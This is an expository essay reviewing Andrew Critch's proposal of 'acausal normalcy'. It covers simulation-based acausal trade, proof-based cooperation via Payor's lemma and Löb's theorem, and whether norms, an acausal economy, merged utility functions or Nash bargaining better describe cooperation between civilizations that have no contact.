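# Acausal normalcy: shared norms as an alternative to simulation-based trade

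## Trade without contact, and the proposal to replace it with norms

Acausal normalcy is a thesis about agents that can reason about one another but can never communicate or otherwise affect one another. Andrew Critch, who cofounded the Center for Applied Rationality and works on open source game theory (the study of games between programs that can read each other's code), proposed it in his March 2023 essay *Acausal normalcy*. He wanted to correct stories in which such agents bargain in pairs, with each bargain depending on a detailed simulation of the other side. Critch holds that shared norms would matter more than these bargains. He thinks that agents could work out the norms with fairly little computation, and that many of them, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home, would look familiar to humans.

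### A bargain between civilizations that never meet

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents with no causal contact, in which each does what the other wants because it has reasoned that the other does the same. In Critch's example, Civilization A, an advanced human civilization, cares about animal welfare, and Civilization B cares about what it regards as beautiful paperclips. A makes some paperclips, which it has no use for, and B gives some animals happy lives.

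Both can benefit if effort spent on one goal in one place has diminishing returns. A's last unit of effort on animals at home may do less good than B's first unit would do in B's territory. This assumes that A cares about animals it will never see, but people already care about strangers in distant countries and even about the sufferings of the dead.

*Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a plain-language introduction, points out that in ordinary trade the parties meet to learn each other's terms, and afterwards each checks that the other delivered. Acausal traders can do neither. They also have no courts, no reputations to protect and no means of retaliation. According to *Acausal trade*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, the idea grew out of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players who cannot communicate each do better by defecting whatever the other does, although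 both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

So why should A bother? If B is going to look after the animals anyway, A can save its steel. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* raises exactly this objection, and a little arithmetic shows what an answer would need. Let b be the value to A of B's help, and c the cost to A of making paperclips. Making them pays, for an agent that treats its own choice as evidence, when

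b × [P(B helps, given that A helps) − P(B helps, given that A does not)] > c.

If b is 10 and c is 1, then for helping to be worthwhile to A, B must be more than ten percentage points more likely to help if A helps than if A doesn't. Doubt about whether B exists or how B thinks shrinks this difference. If B's conduct has no connection with A's, the difference is zero and A's help is a gift. Causal decision theory counts only an act's effects, so it always puts the difference at zero for agents without contact.

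There are two reasons people don't stop there, both given in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023). First, the universe is probably very large or infinite, so it probably contains agents similar enough to humans that human choices are evidence about theirs. Second, under some decision theories, including evidential and functional decision theory, an agent should take such evidence into account. Under these theories, two copies of the same program should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because whatever one does, the other does too.

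Unlike the two copies, the agents in acausal trade, A and B, may differ in their goals and in how they think, so they must predict each other's choices instead of relying on being alike. If A plans to seem cooperative and then back out at the last moment, B will foresee this if it predicts well enough, and will withhold its help. Acausal trade therefore depends on each side having a way to know what the other will do.

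### Simulation and its regress

In the standard account, each civilization learns what a particular partner would do by simulating it, which is called simulation-based trade. A simulates B and watches what B does. But B's decision depends on what B expects of A, so the simulated B must itself be simulating A, that simulated A must be simulating B, and so on. Through these nested simulations, the two civilizations can supposedly hold something like a negotiation and settle what each will do at home.

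If two agents literally simulate each other, the nested simulations never end. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) illustrates the problem with a small program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The program simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. This works well against a fixed opponent. Against another program of the same design, it never produces an answer, because each simulation must wait for the result of another.

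Oesterheld published a fix in 2019. Before simulating anything, the program cooperates outright with some small probability ε. Eventually a program in the chain cooperates without simulating another, and the result passes back up through the levels. With ε at 1 percent, the chain averages about a hundred programs.

Stopping after a single layer of simulation would take less computation, but it can fail to support cooperation. Kovarik and colleagues show why in a different set-up, where a device shows both players a simulation of their own encounter before they move. If the simulated players have no such device, anyone who has watched a simulation knows that they are real and that their choice can no longer influence the other player's. Mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. If the device also works inside the simulations, with a small chance at each level that it shows nothing, no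 player can tell whether they are real or simulated. Defection benefits a player only in reality, and any given player is far more likely to be in a simulation, so cooperation becomes stable. The game is then strategically equivalent to one repeated indefinitely.

That equivalence means that simulation-based trade, like repeated games, can support unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. The threat of defection that sustains cooperation can also hold a player to bad terms. In one of the paper's examples, a player has to accept being exploited whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten. Worries like these have given acausal trade a sinister reputation, especially through stories of the "basilisk", a hypothetical being that punishes people who knew of it and did not help create it.

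Simulation also requires A to know whom to simulate. In the simplest model in *Acausal trade: Introduction*, each agent sits in a separate room, exists only with some probability, and may be unsure of the others' values. Another commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* thinks this rules out the usual two-party picture, because there are more possible partners than atoms in the visible universe and A has no description of any of them. Even a superintelligence that had solved the regress would therefore have no specific partner to simulate.

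### Three corrections

Critch agrees that A and B might have something to offer each other without any causal channel between them, but he thinks the standard story is wrong in three places.

Critch's first correction is that A and B can each write out an argument or a formal proof about the other instead of simulating each other, which he claims takes much less computation. Such an argument has to be self-validating, meaning that it concerns agents who are considering that same argument and still reaches its conclusion in finitely many steps. His preferred tool is Payor's lemma, a short result in the logic of provability. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) provides at least a small-scale precedent, in which two programs running in separate rooms cooperate because each finds a proof that the other will.

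Critch says that nested arguments naturally avoid stack overflows, the crashes that occur when a program calls itself too many times, while nested simulations do not. Given the repair with ε, this is too strong if it means that simulation cannot be made to stop. But he needs only the weaker claim that simulating a hundred nested civilizations takes far more computation than a few lines of logic. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Acausal normalcy* raises a harder question, saying that the whole point of nesting simulations was to create a dependence between agents who would otherwise have none. Simulation lets each side see what the other is actually playing and respond in kind. Without it, on this view, A can deal only with agents it can prove will cooperate if A does. In terms of the inequality above, an argument can replace simulation only if it also keeps the difference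 in the brackets above zero.

The second correction is to trade with more partners. Critch calls the total of all acausal trades the acausal economy, and he thinks A should estimate what that economy values and produce it, so that many civilizations reward A at once. Paperclips are a poor choice because so few civilizations would want them, and he expects that far more care about other concepts that are about as simple. This partly answers the complaint about unknown partners, since one can sometimes estimate what a group wants without being able to describe any of its members. However, one must still work out who is in the group, which is also hard.

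Critch argues that civilizations that reason about one another influence which values and norms are upheld, as well as what is traded. He calls civilizations in this role an acausal society. They can agree on rules against harming third parties, which he says are as simple to write down as trades. They can also refuse certain kinds of trade to press for a norm, as states do with an embargo. A civilization that considers only what it can trade overlooks its own influence, however small, on what the society tolerates.

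### Why "normalcy"

The title plays on the words "normal", meaning common, and "normative", meaning what agents agree is desirable. Critch thinks that each produces the other and that Schelling points link them. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is the option people choose when they must match one another without communicating, because it stands out to all of them.

Two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow during the day, but the phone network fails before they can settle on a place. Both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon.

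*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (February 2026) gives the example of two people who must meet but can't communicate. A tower is a better place to meet than a café only because each expects the other to think of it. Critch builds a test for norms on this idea, since norms could work in a similar way. If most civilizations ask permission before entering another's territory, asking is the obvious candidate for a rule that everyone approves, and once they approve it, more of them will ask.

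The loop explains how a norm could persist once it is established, but not which norm becomes established, because any sufficiently common practice could reinforce itself in the same way. Critch also says he chose the title because many of the resulting norms are ones that humans commonly endorse. But norms that are common among civilizations in general aren't necessarily common among humans, so this claim needs a separate argument about the content of the norms.

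He is optimistic because people have long reasoned this way. Moral philosophy, and to some extent theology, is the human pursuit he says comes closest to writing down an argument about how beings who reflect on what they should do ought to act. He grants that many moral philosophers would not accept this description of their work.

### What Critch claims, and what he disclaims

Critch gives four aims. He wants to dispel myths about acausal trade, especially by arguing that it contains no powerful information hazards (facts that harm those who learn them) that survive careful reasoning. He also wants to show that acausal norms resemble ordinary human norms more than any particular acausal trade resembles human trade. His third aim is to affirm AI safety as a straightforward priority, which acausal considerations neither settle nor undermine. Finally, he hopes that thinking about the subject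 will lead people to treat each other a bit better.

The first aim is partly a response to a few people who told Critch that thinking about acausal trade had damaged the mental health of people they knew. He blames the way the topic is framed, with its fixation on worst-case trades, and says he means his conclusion to comfort worried readers rather than dismiss them. His wish to reassure them is not evidence that the conclusion is correct.

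Critch says he is no expert on moral philosophy and has not read much of its literature, but he thinks he can contribute from mathematics. He only begins to address which human values are likely to be acausally normal, and he says he is skipping the detailed argument for his main candidate. He also says the essay does not offer a comprehensive solution to AI safety. Humans already break many of these norms, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them.

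What remains is a chain of five premises, and a reader can accept some of them while rejecting others.

1. Reasoning about other agents is cheaper than simulating them, and it can support the same kind of agreement.
2. A civilization does better to attend to what a whole society of civilizations values than to look for a single partner.
3. The likeliest content of the shared norms is respect for boundaries, such as a skin, a firewall or a national border, which others should cross only with consent.
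4. Civilizations with very different histories would converge on the same norms, or at least recognize the same ones.
5. Enough of them would comply for the norms to make a difference to how anyone behaves.

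## Reasoning about other agents in place of simulating them

Reasoning about an agent can take less computation than simulating it. This is easy to accept for simple programs. For example, a program that adds up every whole number from one to a billion and prints the total has to do a billion additions. Someone who knows that the first n whole numbers sum to n(n + 1)/2 can read the program and work out that it will print 500,000,000,500,000,000 without running it.

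There is also a general reason to expect arguments to do at least as well as simulations. Replying to a reader of *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch calls simulations "just a special case of proofs". A step-by-step record of a program's run proves what the program outputs, so the shortest proof is never much longer than the record and may be far shorter. But somebody has to find the shorter proof, and for some programs no shorter proof exists.

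Agents whose decisions depend on each other are a harder case, because a naive simulation of them never finishes and leaves no record to shorten. For these agents, Critch uses Payor's lemma, which James Payor found and Critch published in his 2023 post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*.

### Payor's lemma

In provability logic, □x means that x is provable in a fixed formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The formula x → y means "if x, then y".

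One might expect □x → x to come for free, since whatever is provable ought to be true. But no consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself for every x. The lemma therefore treats □x → x as something to establish, using two rules:

- **Necessitation.** If the system proves x, it also proves □x. Having found a proof, it can check that the proof exists.
- **Distributivity.** If x → y is provable and x is provable, then y is provable. In symbols, □(x → y) → (□x → □y).

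Payor's lemma states that if □(□x → x) → x is provable, then x is provable. The proof takes six lines.

1. x → (□x → x). If x is true, then it is also true that x holds if provable. This is so for any x whatever.
2. □x → □(□x → x). Necessitation puts a □ around line 1, and distributivity carries it to both sides of the arrow.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x. Lines 2 and 3 join end to end.
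5. □(□x → x). Necessitation again, applied to line 4.
6. x. Line 5 supplies what the assumption in line 3 needs.

Only the assumption is circular, since it makes x depend on what is provable about the provability of x, but the proof never needs to nest □ more than two levels deep.

Critch also explains the proof in ordinary English, with x standing for "everyone in the group cooperates". He reads □x as "the group verifies that it will cooperate", so □x → x means that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, then it does. He calls this property trustworthiness. A group can lack it, because a formal verifier can have bugs and people can misunderstand themselves. Critch assumes that the group will cooperate once it has verified that it is trustworthy.

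Now suppose the group verifiably cooperates. A group that cooperates is trustworthy in Critch's sense, so this group is verifiably trustworthy and, by the assumption, cooperates. Verified cooperation therefore leads to actual cooperation, which is the definition of trustworthiness. This argument verifies by logic alone that the group is trustworthy, so by the assumption the group cooperates.

A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a 2025 essay, likens this to an assurance contract, in which each person pledges money to a project but pays only if enough others pledge too. Signing one is a much easier decision than donating unconditionally. In this analogy, the lemma guarantees that the project gets funded if everyone signs.

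Critch's theorem applies the lemma to separate agents, and he states it for three. Let E be the statement that all three cooperate. Each agent has its own proof system, and these systems can differ as long as each includes Peano arithmetic. Let □ now mean that all three systems prove the statement that follows. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □E → E, meaning that if all three systems prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone does. Together, the three conditions give □(□E → E) → E. This is the lemma's assumption with E in place of x, so E is provable and everyone cooperates.

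Each agent could instead reason about the other two separately. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* notes that this also leads to cooperation, but the proof is longer and much more nested, with A considering what B concludes about C, and so on. The short proof depends on all three agents asking the same question about the group.

### What it adds to Löb's theorem

Critch's theorem belongs to open source game theory, where the players submit programs to play for them. Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that such program games have a very wide range of equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players can submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this arrangement is extremely fragile. If someone from another community writes the same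 program slightly differently, the two versions defect on each other.

An agent can use proofs to recognize a cooperator whose code differs from its own. In 2014 Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot, a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will. Two FairBots with different code cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Löb's theorem explains why. It states that if □x → x is provable, where □x means "x is provable", then x is provable. Let x be "both FairBots cooperate". If x is provable, each FairBot can prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and x is true. This establishes □x → x, and x then follows by Löb's theorem.

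Löb's theorem is usually presented as a limitation, because it means that a system can prove its own reliability about x only when it can already prove x, but FairBot makes use of it. The standard proof of the theorem uses an extra sentence constructed to refer to its own provability, which the proof of Payor's lemma does not need.

Critch reports that his approach is "roughly 3x more efficient" than earlier ones. This figure compares the six lines above with about eighteen lines for a proof of group cooperation that begins by proving Löb's theorem. It does not compare the approach with simulation. Even as a comparison between proofs, it includes the work of proving Löb's theorem, which agents would need to do only once.

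Payor's condition does not produce a new kind of cooperator, at least in the two-player case. Suppose an agent cooperates exactly when it can prove "if my cooperation is provable, you will cooperate". According to *Is there only one FairBot?*, this is another formula for the original FairBot. But it makes it easier to see that such agents cooperate. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post from March 2026, shows that they do by using Kripke frames, a standard device of modal logic in which □x is true in a possible world when x is true in every world visible from it.

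Suppose that A and B both follow Payor's condition and that A defects. Then A has no proof that "if A's cooperation is provable, B cooperates", so there must be a visible world where A's cooperation is provable but B defects. By the same reasoning applied to B, there must be a second world, visible from the first, where B's cooperation is provable but A defects. But A's cooperation is provable in the first world, so A must cooperate in every world visible from it, including the second. This is a contradiction, so A cannot have defected.

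One can read the middle world as A's model of B, and the last world as B's model of A within that model. The reasoning still contains nested models of the other agent, but it needs only two layers, while the post's proof by Löb's theorem needed four.

### Whether A's help still makes a difference

If A and B are both FairBots, A's help still makes B's help more likely even without simulation, which answers one objection to dropping it. If A were replaced by a program that always defects, B would find no proof of cooperation and would also defect, assuming its proof system is consistent. A comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives a short proof that an agent with Payor's condition cooperates only if its partner provably cooperates, so nobody can exploit it if its proofs are sound.

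The problem is that FairBot also cooperates with a partner who cooperates no matter what. In logic, "if A's cooperation is provable, B cooperates" is true whenever B cooperates, even if B's choice doesn't depend on A. A then makes a sacrifice to help B even though this doesn't change what B does, which was the original objection to acausal trade.

Barasz and colleagues described a program for this, called PrudentBot. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. To prove the second condition, PrudentBot needs a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Proving that FairBot would defect against an unconditional defector requires this assumption because an inconsistent system proves everything, including that the defector cooperates.

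*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* tries to build a PrudentBot from Payor's condition. In a later comment, the same writer concludes that the design seems to fail, because the consistency assumption has to hold inside the agent's picture of its opponent as well as in reality. Proof can test whether help makes a difference, but the six-line argument Critch recommends omits this test, which is partly why it is so short.

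Readers of his post found another oddity. If an agent could prove that no argument for universal cooperation exists, □E → E would hold trivially because □E would be false, and the agent would cooperate for no good reason. A reply in the comments was that a consistent system can never prove that a statement has no proof of any length, though it can rule out proofs up to some limited length. Real agents have to work with limited lengths, so their designers would have to set the limits carefully to prevent this unjustified cooperation.

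### The case for simulation

Cooper and colleagues consider proof-based programs but choose simulation as more practical. If the opponent is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output, but one can still run it. A simulating program is also easy to write, and it treats two opponents alike if they behave alike, even if they are built differently.

With Oesterheld's fix, the regress of simulations ends after an average of twenty programs if ε, the chance that a program cooperates outright, is 5 percent. This may well take less computation than searching for a proof when the programs are small. Critch's case for reasoning over simulation is stronger for civilizations, provided anyone can find the proof at all.

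Critch's approach also compares better with simulation as the number of agents grows. If Oesterheld's program cooperates without simulating anyone with probability ε, then with two opponents to simulate, each copy starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average. When ε is 5 percent, that is 1.9, which gives an average of about six hundred simulations at the tenth level alone, and the process may never end. The average number per level stops growing only if ε is at least one half, and a program that cooperates blindly half the time is easy to exploit. With a hundred opponents, ε would have to be at least 99 percent. In Critch's theorem, each additional member adds one more condition of the same form, and the lemma's proof is still six lines long.

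A program that simulates only one opponent, picked at random, fails in a three-player game described by Cooper and colleagues. Players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 units or take 8 for themselves. Player 1's only power is to punish one of them by moving 3 units to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, it can't tell whether player 2 is cheating or retaliating against player 3, so it doesn't know whom to punish.

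Their solution uses a random sequence that all the programs can read. Each program reads a number of steps T from the sequence, then simulates everyone, including itself, at earlier steps. It gives the simulated programs a shortened sequence, so they have fewer steps left and the nesting ends after at most T levels. As with the device of Kovarik and colleagues, no program can tell whether it is inside a simulation. With the shared sequence, simulation can sustain any feasible set of payoffs in which every player gets strictly more than the others could hold it down to.

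The paper proves that without a shared random sequence, simulation-based programs can't reach all the equilibria that Tennenholtz's programs can. They can still cooperate in the three-player game, because each player's payoff there is the sum of what each of the three contributes. The restriction matters for acausal trade because civilizations without contact have no shared source of randomness. A public sequence such as the digits of π probably wouldn't work, because a program could look up its place in the digits, detect that some were missing from the front, and infer that it was inside a simulation.

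A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* objects that Critch has shown at most that civilizations shouldn't rely mainly on simulation. Reasoning and simulation presumably both have diminishing returns, so a civilization that had already done a lot of reasoning might still gain something from a few simulations. It could also combine the two methods. The commenter adds that simulations need not be nested, because one can use the result of a simulation already run instead of running an inner one.

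In Cooper and colleagues' program, with three players and twenty steps, running every nested simulation separately would take about a trillion program runs. But all the simulations of a given player at a given step receive the same inputs, so only about sixty are different. A program that could store and reuse results would need to run each of these only once. Comparing a few lines of logic with an endless series of nested simulations therefore overstates the advantage of logic.

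Simulation can also influence causal decision theorists, who have no reason to help agents they have no contact with, whatever arguments they consider. But a causal decision theorist that thinks it may be inside a simulation has an ordinary causal reason to behave well, because its choice may affect whoever is running the simulation. If many civilizations reason causally, a civilization that gives up simulation loses a way of dealing with all of them. Critch's proposal works best if most of the agents that matter already accept some form of acausal reasoning.

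### From programs to civilizations

Writing out a six-line proof takes little computation, but finding one may take a lot. A blind search through strings of a hundred symbols from a twenty-symbol alphabet would cover about 10^130 candidates. A sensible agent wouldn't search this way, and could learn the lemma once and reuse it, as people do with theorems. Still, the number of lines in a finished proof doesn't include the computation needed to find it.

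The lemma also counts a statement as provable if it has a proof of any length, and no physical agent can consider all possible proofs. Critch dealt with this problem for Löb's theorem in his 2016 paper, which replaces "there is a proof" with "there is a proof of at most k characters". He showed that a version of the theorem still holds and that FairBots with limited proof searches still cooperate if k is large enough. When a reader asked about the same problem for Payor's lemma, he replied under his 2023 post with a conjecture about short, medium and long proofs, and said he hadn't yet written the calculations out precisely.

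A bigger gap is the lemma's assumption that the group will provably cooperate on verified trustworthiness, which depends on how the other members behave. In a program game, A can look for this in B's source code, but A has no source code to read for a civilization that no one has observed. If A merely supposes that B cooperates on verified trustworthiness, the six lines prove only that cooperation follows from that supposition, and A must still work out how likely the supposition is.

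A and B could get around this by handing the decision to the same small procedure. Each would then need to understand the procedure, but could ignore most of the other's complexity. This would make the proof easier, though each would still need reason to believe that the other had chosen that procedure and would follow it.

A is therefore likely to have only probabilities about B, not proofs. *Comparing Payor & Löb* argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem works poorly in this situation. Someone can be confident that their opinion about x is accurate and still consider x very unlikely, so trust in one's own judgement about x is no longer enough to establish x. Small differences between the agents' proof systems can also determine whether they cooperate, even if each agent is nearly sure that both systems are sound.

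Payor's lemma does better because its proof applies distributivity only to line 1, which is certain. Distributivity fails for ordinary confidence, since someone who is 90 percent sure of x, and 90 percent sure that x implies y, may be only 80 percent sure of y. But if x certainly implies y, then y is at least as probable as x. The proof's six lines therefore still hold when □x is read as "the probability of x is above a given threshold", provided the agents have suitably coherent beliefs about their own beliefs. Members of a group then cooperate when the evidence that everyone will cooperate passes the most cautious member's threshold.

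This is promising for agents who can't read each other's code, but it has two limits. The ideal probabilities in the construction are uncomputable, so real agents could only approximate them. Agents must also be certain of the lemma's assumption that every member of the group follows the rule, even though the probabilistic version lets them be unsure whether the group will cooperate. The result therefore doesn't cover a civilization that is unsure whether anyone else follows the rule.

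Some commenters think A should model the population of possible partners instead of trying to know individual ones. One of them compares this to predicting human behaviour from governments, cultures and economies, which works tolerably well without simulating each person. A rough model of all civilizations might likewise give A most of what it would learn from simulating each one exactly. Another commenter doubts that such useful regularities exist across all possible worlds, and suspects that trading with arbitrary partners requires a perfectly accurate simulation. The first commenter concedes that the best arguments for such regularities come from the physics of this universe and may not apply in others.

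These two views conflict less than they seem to. If A wants a bargain tailored to one peculiar partner, small errors about that partner may ruin it, so demanding exactness is reasonable. Critch wants A to look for rules that very many civilizations would accept, and a rough model could be enough for that. His approach does lose something, because A can learn from a rough model what civilizations tend to do, but not whether any of them would act differently if A did.

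A could get that dependence from similarity instead. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Acausal normalcy* asks how far Critch's idea differs from evidential cooperation in large worlds, the view that an agent should help the values of distant agents who reason as it does, because its own choice is evidence of theirs. That view requires neither simulation nor proofs about anyone's source code, but it covers only agents who reason alike. If Critch's civilizations rely on such evidence, their choices depend on each other because they reason alike, and Payor's lemma models only how their reasoning can end.

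Critch uses moral reflection to extend the theorem to civilizations. He describes people who reflect on whether reflection would support a norm and, if they find that it would, support it. He says that their reasoning ends without a regress "in exactly the same way" as the lemma. That claim is too strong, because the lemma depends on provability obeying exact rules, and human reflection may not. Necessitation, for instance, would require people to recognize every conclusion of sound reflection as one, but people who reflect carefully often still doubt the result or disagree about whether reflection supports a norm. The lemma does answer the natural complaint that Critch's proposal is viciously circular, by showing that such reflection needn't be. But it doesn't guarantee that people who reflect this way will reach a conclusion, or that they will reach the same one.

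The lemma holds for any x. *Comparing Payor & Löb* notes that Critch's strategy is designed for a known game in which someone has already defined cooperation. If E stands for "every member attacks outsiders", the same six lines prove that every member will attack if they satisfy the assumption. A commenter there warns that for a bad x, an agent with the property □x → x is a fatalist who brings about a disaster because it looks certain. The members therefore have to judge x before they adopt the rule. They also have to pick the same x, because a group that satisfied the assumption for both "everyone drives on the left" and "everyone drives on the right" could prove a contradiction.

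## Norms of a whole society in place of trades with one partner

Critch thinks civilizations that can reason their way to an agreement would agree on norms more often than on the trades described in the standard story.

A trade binds only the parties who make it. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* defines a mutually beneficial trade as an exchange of resources that helps each party survive, grow or reproduce. To make an acausal trade with agent B, agent A has to know what B wants and whether B's help depends on A's.

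A norm is a statement that a kind of conduct is good or bad, such as "stealing is bad", and it applies to everyone capable of that conduct. Critch uses the word even for statements nobody follows. His example is that it is good to eat three grams of uranium with applesauce on Tuesdays at 3:05 pm. A civilization can recognize a norm without endorsing it, or endorse it without following it, as hypocrites do. To find a norm, A needs to know what civilizations in general have reason to approve, which may be easier than learning what B wants. But A can know the norm without knowing who will follow it, or whether anyone will treat A better for following it.

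One can also describe a norm as a very large trade. For example, everyone refrains from stealing in return for everyone else doing the same. Even under this description, the terms are the same for everyone, and nobody has to choose a partner.

### From a partner to an economy

By making what many civilizations value, as Critch advises, A could get a much larger reward. Suppose A can put its effort into either paperclips, which one civilization in a million wants, or something that one in ten wants. If every satisfied civilization gives the same reward, the second option brings A 100,000 times as much. A doesn't have to make a separate copy for each civilization, because they want the thing to exist and will never possess it. In a later review posted under *Acausal normalcy*, the reviewer doubts several of Critch's other claims but mostly agrees that thinking about the acausal economy as a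 whole is useful.

This argument considers demand but not supply. If every civilization works out which product is most popular and makes it, one more unit may be worth very little, because of the same diminishing returns that made trade attractive. Civilizations that value something also tend to make it for themselves. A and B could gain from trade because they wanted different things, so A might do better with a less popular product that it can make with unusually few resources. A should still consider the whole economy, but it needs to estimate the value of another unit of each product, which depends on what others are already making as well as on what they want.

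Each customer also has less reason to do its part when A has many customers. If B is A's only customer and gives nothing in return, B loses its paperclips. If A has a thousand customers, each can expect A to carry on whether or not it gives anything in return. If they all reason this way, A gets nothing. Economists call such a product a public good, and someone who benefits from it without contributing a free rider. Critch's essay doesn't discuss this problem, which becomes worse when civilizations agree on norms.

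### From an economy to a society

Some trades are bad for everyone except the traders. Suppose A and B each gain 1 from a trade, and a thousand other civilizations each lose 0.01. The traders gain 2 in total and the others lose 10. Economists call harm to people outside a deal an externality. Nothing A makes can physically reach the other civilizations, so they lose only because they care about what happens in places they will never see. But acausal trade already depends on civilizations caring about such things.

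A rule against harming outsiders may be as simple to write down as a trade, as Critch says, but somebody has to decide which dislikes count as harm. If all of them count, a civilization that detests music could object to anyone in the universe playing it, but if none do, there are no acausal externalities to prevent. Respect for boundaries, Critch's main candidate for a shared norm, would be one way to decide which ones count.

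The embargoes that Critch suggests would need wide support. Suppose breaking a norm is worth 1 to a civilization whose acausal trades are worth 10 in total. An embargo will deter that civilization if the participants account for more than a tenth of its trade. A on its own would account for far less. A also can't announce its refusal, so the violator has to work out that A would refuse. And A loses its own gains from trading with the violator, so it is tempted to leave the embargo to others.

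Critch says that each civilization gets "some kind of vote or influence" over what the society values. Nobody counts these votes or can observe A's, so other civilizations can only estimate what civilizations like A would want. A belongs to the population they are estimating, but if there are a billion civilizations of equal weight, A's preference is a billionth of the total. Critch is right that civilizations could agree on more than trades, but A needs a further reason to think that its own vote matters.

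### Why not merge?

In a 2023 comment on *Acausal normalcy*, Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, asked why one should expect norms at all. Each civilization might first work out its ultimate values, then encode them in a utility function, and then merge this function with every other civilization's. Dai didn't claim to know that this would happen, only that he couldn't see how to tell. (He also suspected that much of the acausal economy consists of unaligned AIs, which would make it harder still to predict.)

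A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If A and B merged theirs, both would try to maximize one combined function. Both would make paperclips whenever paperclips added more to the combined total than happy animals did. They would get all the benefits of trade without bargaining over each case. Norms would be at most rules of thumb for maximizing the combined function.

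Another commenter asked whether this would look any different from global free trade. Even a merged civilization would have to divide its work among specialists, because no signal travels faster than light. Someone else replied that, given only the utility functions, the only way to merge n of them is to take a weighted sum, which leaves n − 1 numbers to choose. For A and B, the single number is how much B's utility counts relative to A's, and their whole dispute could be about that.

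Critch told Dai that he would give many reasons if asked for "the reason" that scattered human societies have laws. But his main argument was that a civilization makes itself vulnerable by committing to merge. It has to decide whether, how and how far to merge, and consider that the other side may have altered itself to have hugely exaggerated preferences, becoming what philosophers call a utility monster.

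There is a strong theoretical case for adding utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) credits the economist John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for summing well-being. Mill and Sidgwick had taken it for granted that well-being should be summed. One of Harsanyi's theorems applies when a group and all its members choose consistently under uncertainty. If the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs.

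As the alternative, Critch mentions Nash bargaining, which John Nash proposed in 1950. Its solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains compared with having no agreement.

Suppose A and B are dividing one unit of a resource, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. Let x be A's share. A's utility is 10 times its share. B's was too, until B inflated it to 1,000 times its share.

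- **Sum:** 10x + 1,000(1 − x) = 1,000 − 990x. This is largest when x is 0, so B gets everything.
- **Product:** 10x × 1,000(1 − x) = 10,000x(1 − x). This is largest when x is one half, so each gets half.

B's inflation multiplies the product by 100 for every split, so the best split stays the same. The sum, however, was 10 for every split before B inflated its utility, so even the slightest exaggeration would have given B the whole unit.

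### What the product protects

Critch's reply draws on a series of posts about methods like Nash's. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, uses that name for techniques that tend to maximize a geometric average, found by multiplying quantities and taking a root (the square root for two parties). *unpacking geometric rationality* explains that whatever maximizes the product also maximizes this average. Garrabrant sees Nash bargaining as the choice of someone who doesn't know which party they are and therefore maximizes the geometric average of the parties' expected utilities.

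He points out that a utility function has no natural scale. If B multiplies all its utilities by 100, it still makes the same choices. Anyone who wants to add A's utility to B's, or to maximize the utility of whoever is worse off, therefore has to find a common scale somewhere else. In the example, equalizing the two utilities would give A about 99 percent of the resource, because B needs so little to reach a high number. Under that rule, B would do better to scale its utilities down than up.

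Garrabrant shows that the utilities can be scaled so that the Nash solution is optimal under both methods. Here, half the resource must be worth 1 to each party. Every split then has a sum of 2, and the equal split is best for the worse-off party. Nash's solution is in this sense a compromise between the two ideals, though *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves that it gives more weight to the sum.

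Critch reports Garrabrant's observation that adding the utilities of two parties, A and B, is like having no boundary between them, while multiplying the utilities is like having one. With addition, B's gain can make up for any loss to A, but with multiplication, an outcome that leaves A with nothing scores zero however much B gets. So anyone merging several agents has to decide where to multiply and where to add.

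This decision can greatly change the result. Suppose B has two halves, B₁ and B₂, and each letter in the formula stands for that party's share. If the formula is A × (B₁ + B₂), A gets half. If it is A × B₁ × B₂, each of the three gets a third, so B gains by counting as two parties.

Garrabrant gives a more elaborate example, in which two thirds of a person wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. The person might be in any of five worlds, and an hour of effort does twice as much good in world 2 as in world 1, three times as much in world 3, and so on. If the desire to play counts as one party across all the worlds, Nash bargaining assigns worlds 1 and 2 entirely to games and worlds 3 to 5 entirely to saving the world. If the desire in each world counts as a separate party, the fractions of time spent saving the world in worlds 1 to 5 are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, so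 no player has to give up all their games to benefit players in other worlds.

Maximizing the product doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. Suppose both parties have diminishing returns, with each one's utility equal to the square root of its share, so they split the resource equally. If B then alters itself so that its utility is proportional to its share, the product is largest when A gets one third and B gets two thirds. A is therefore protected if B rescales its utility, but not if B changes the shape of its utility function. B might also improve its position by changing what each side gets if they fail to agree.

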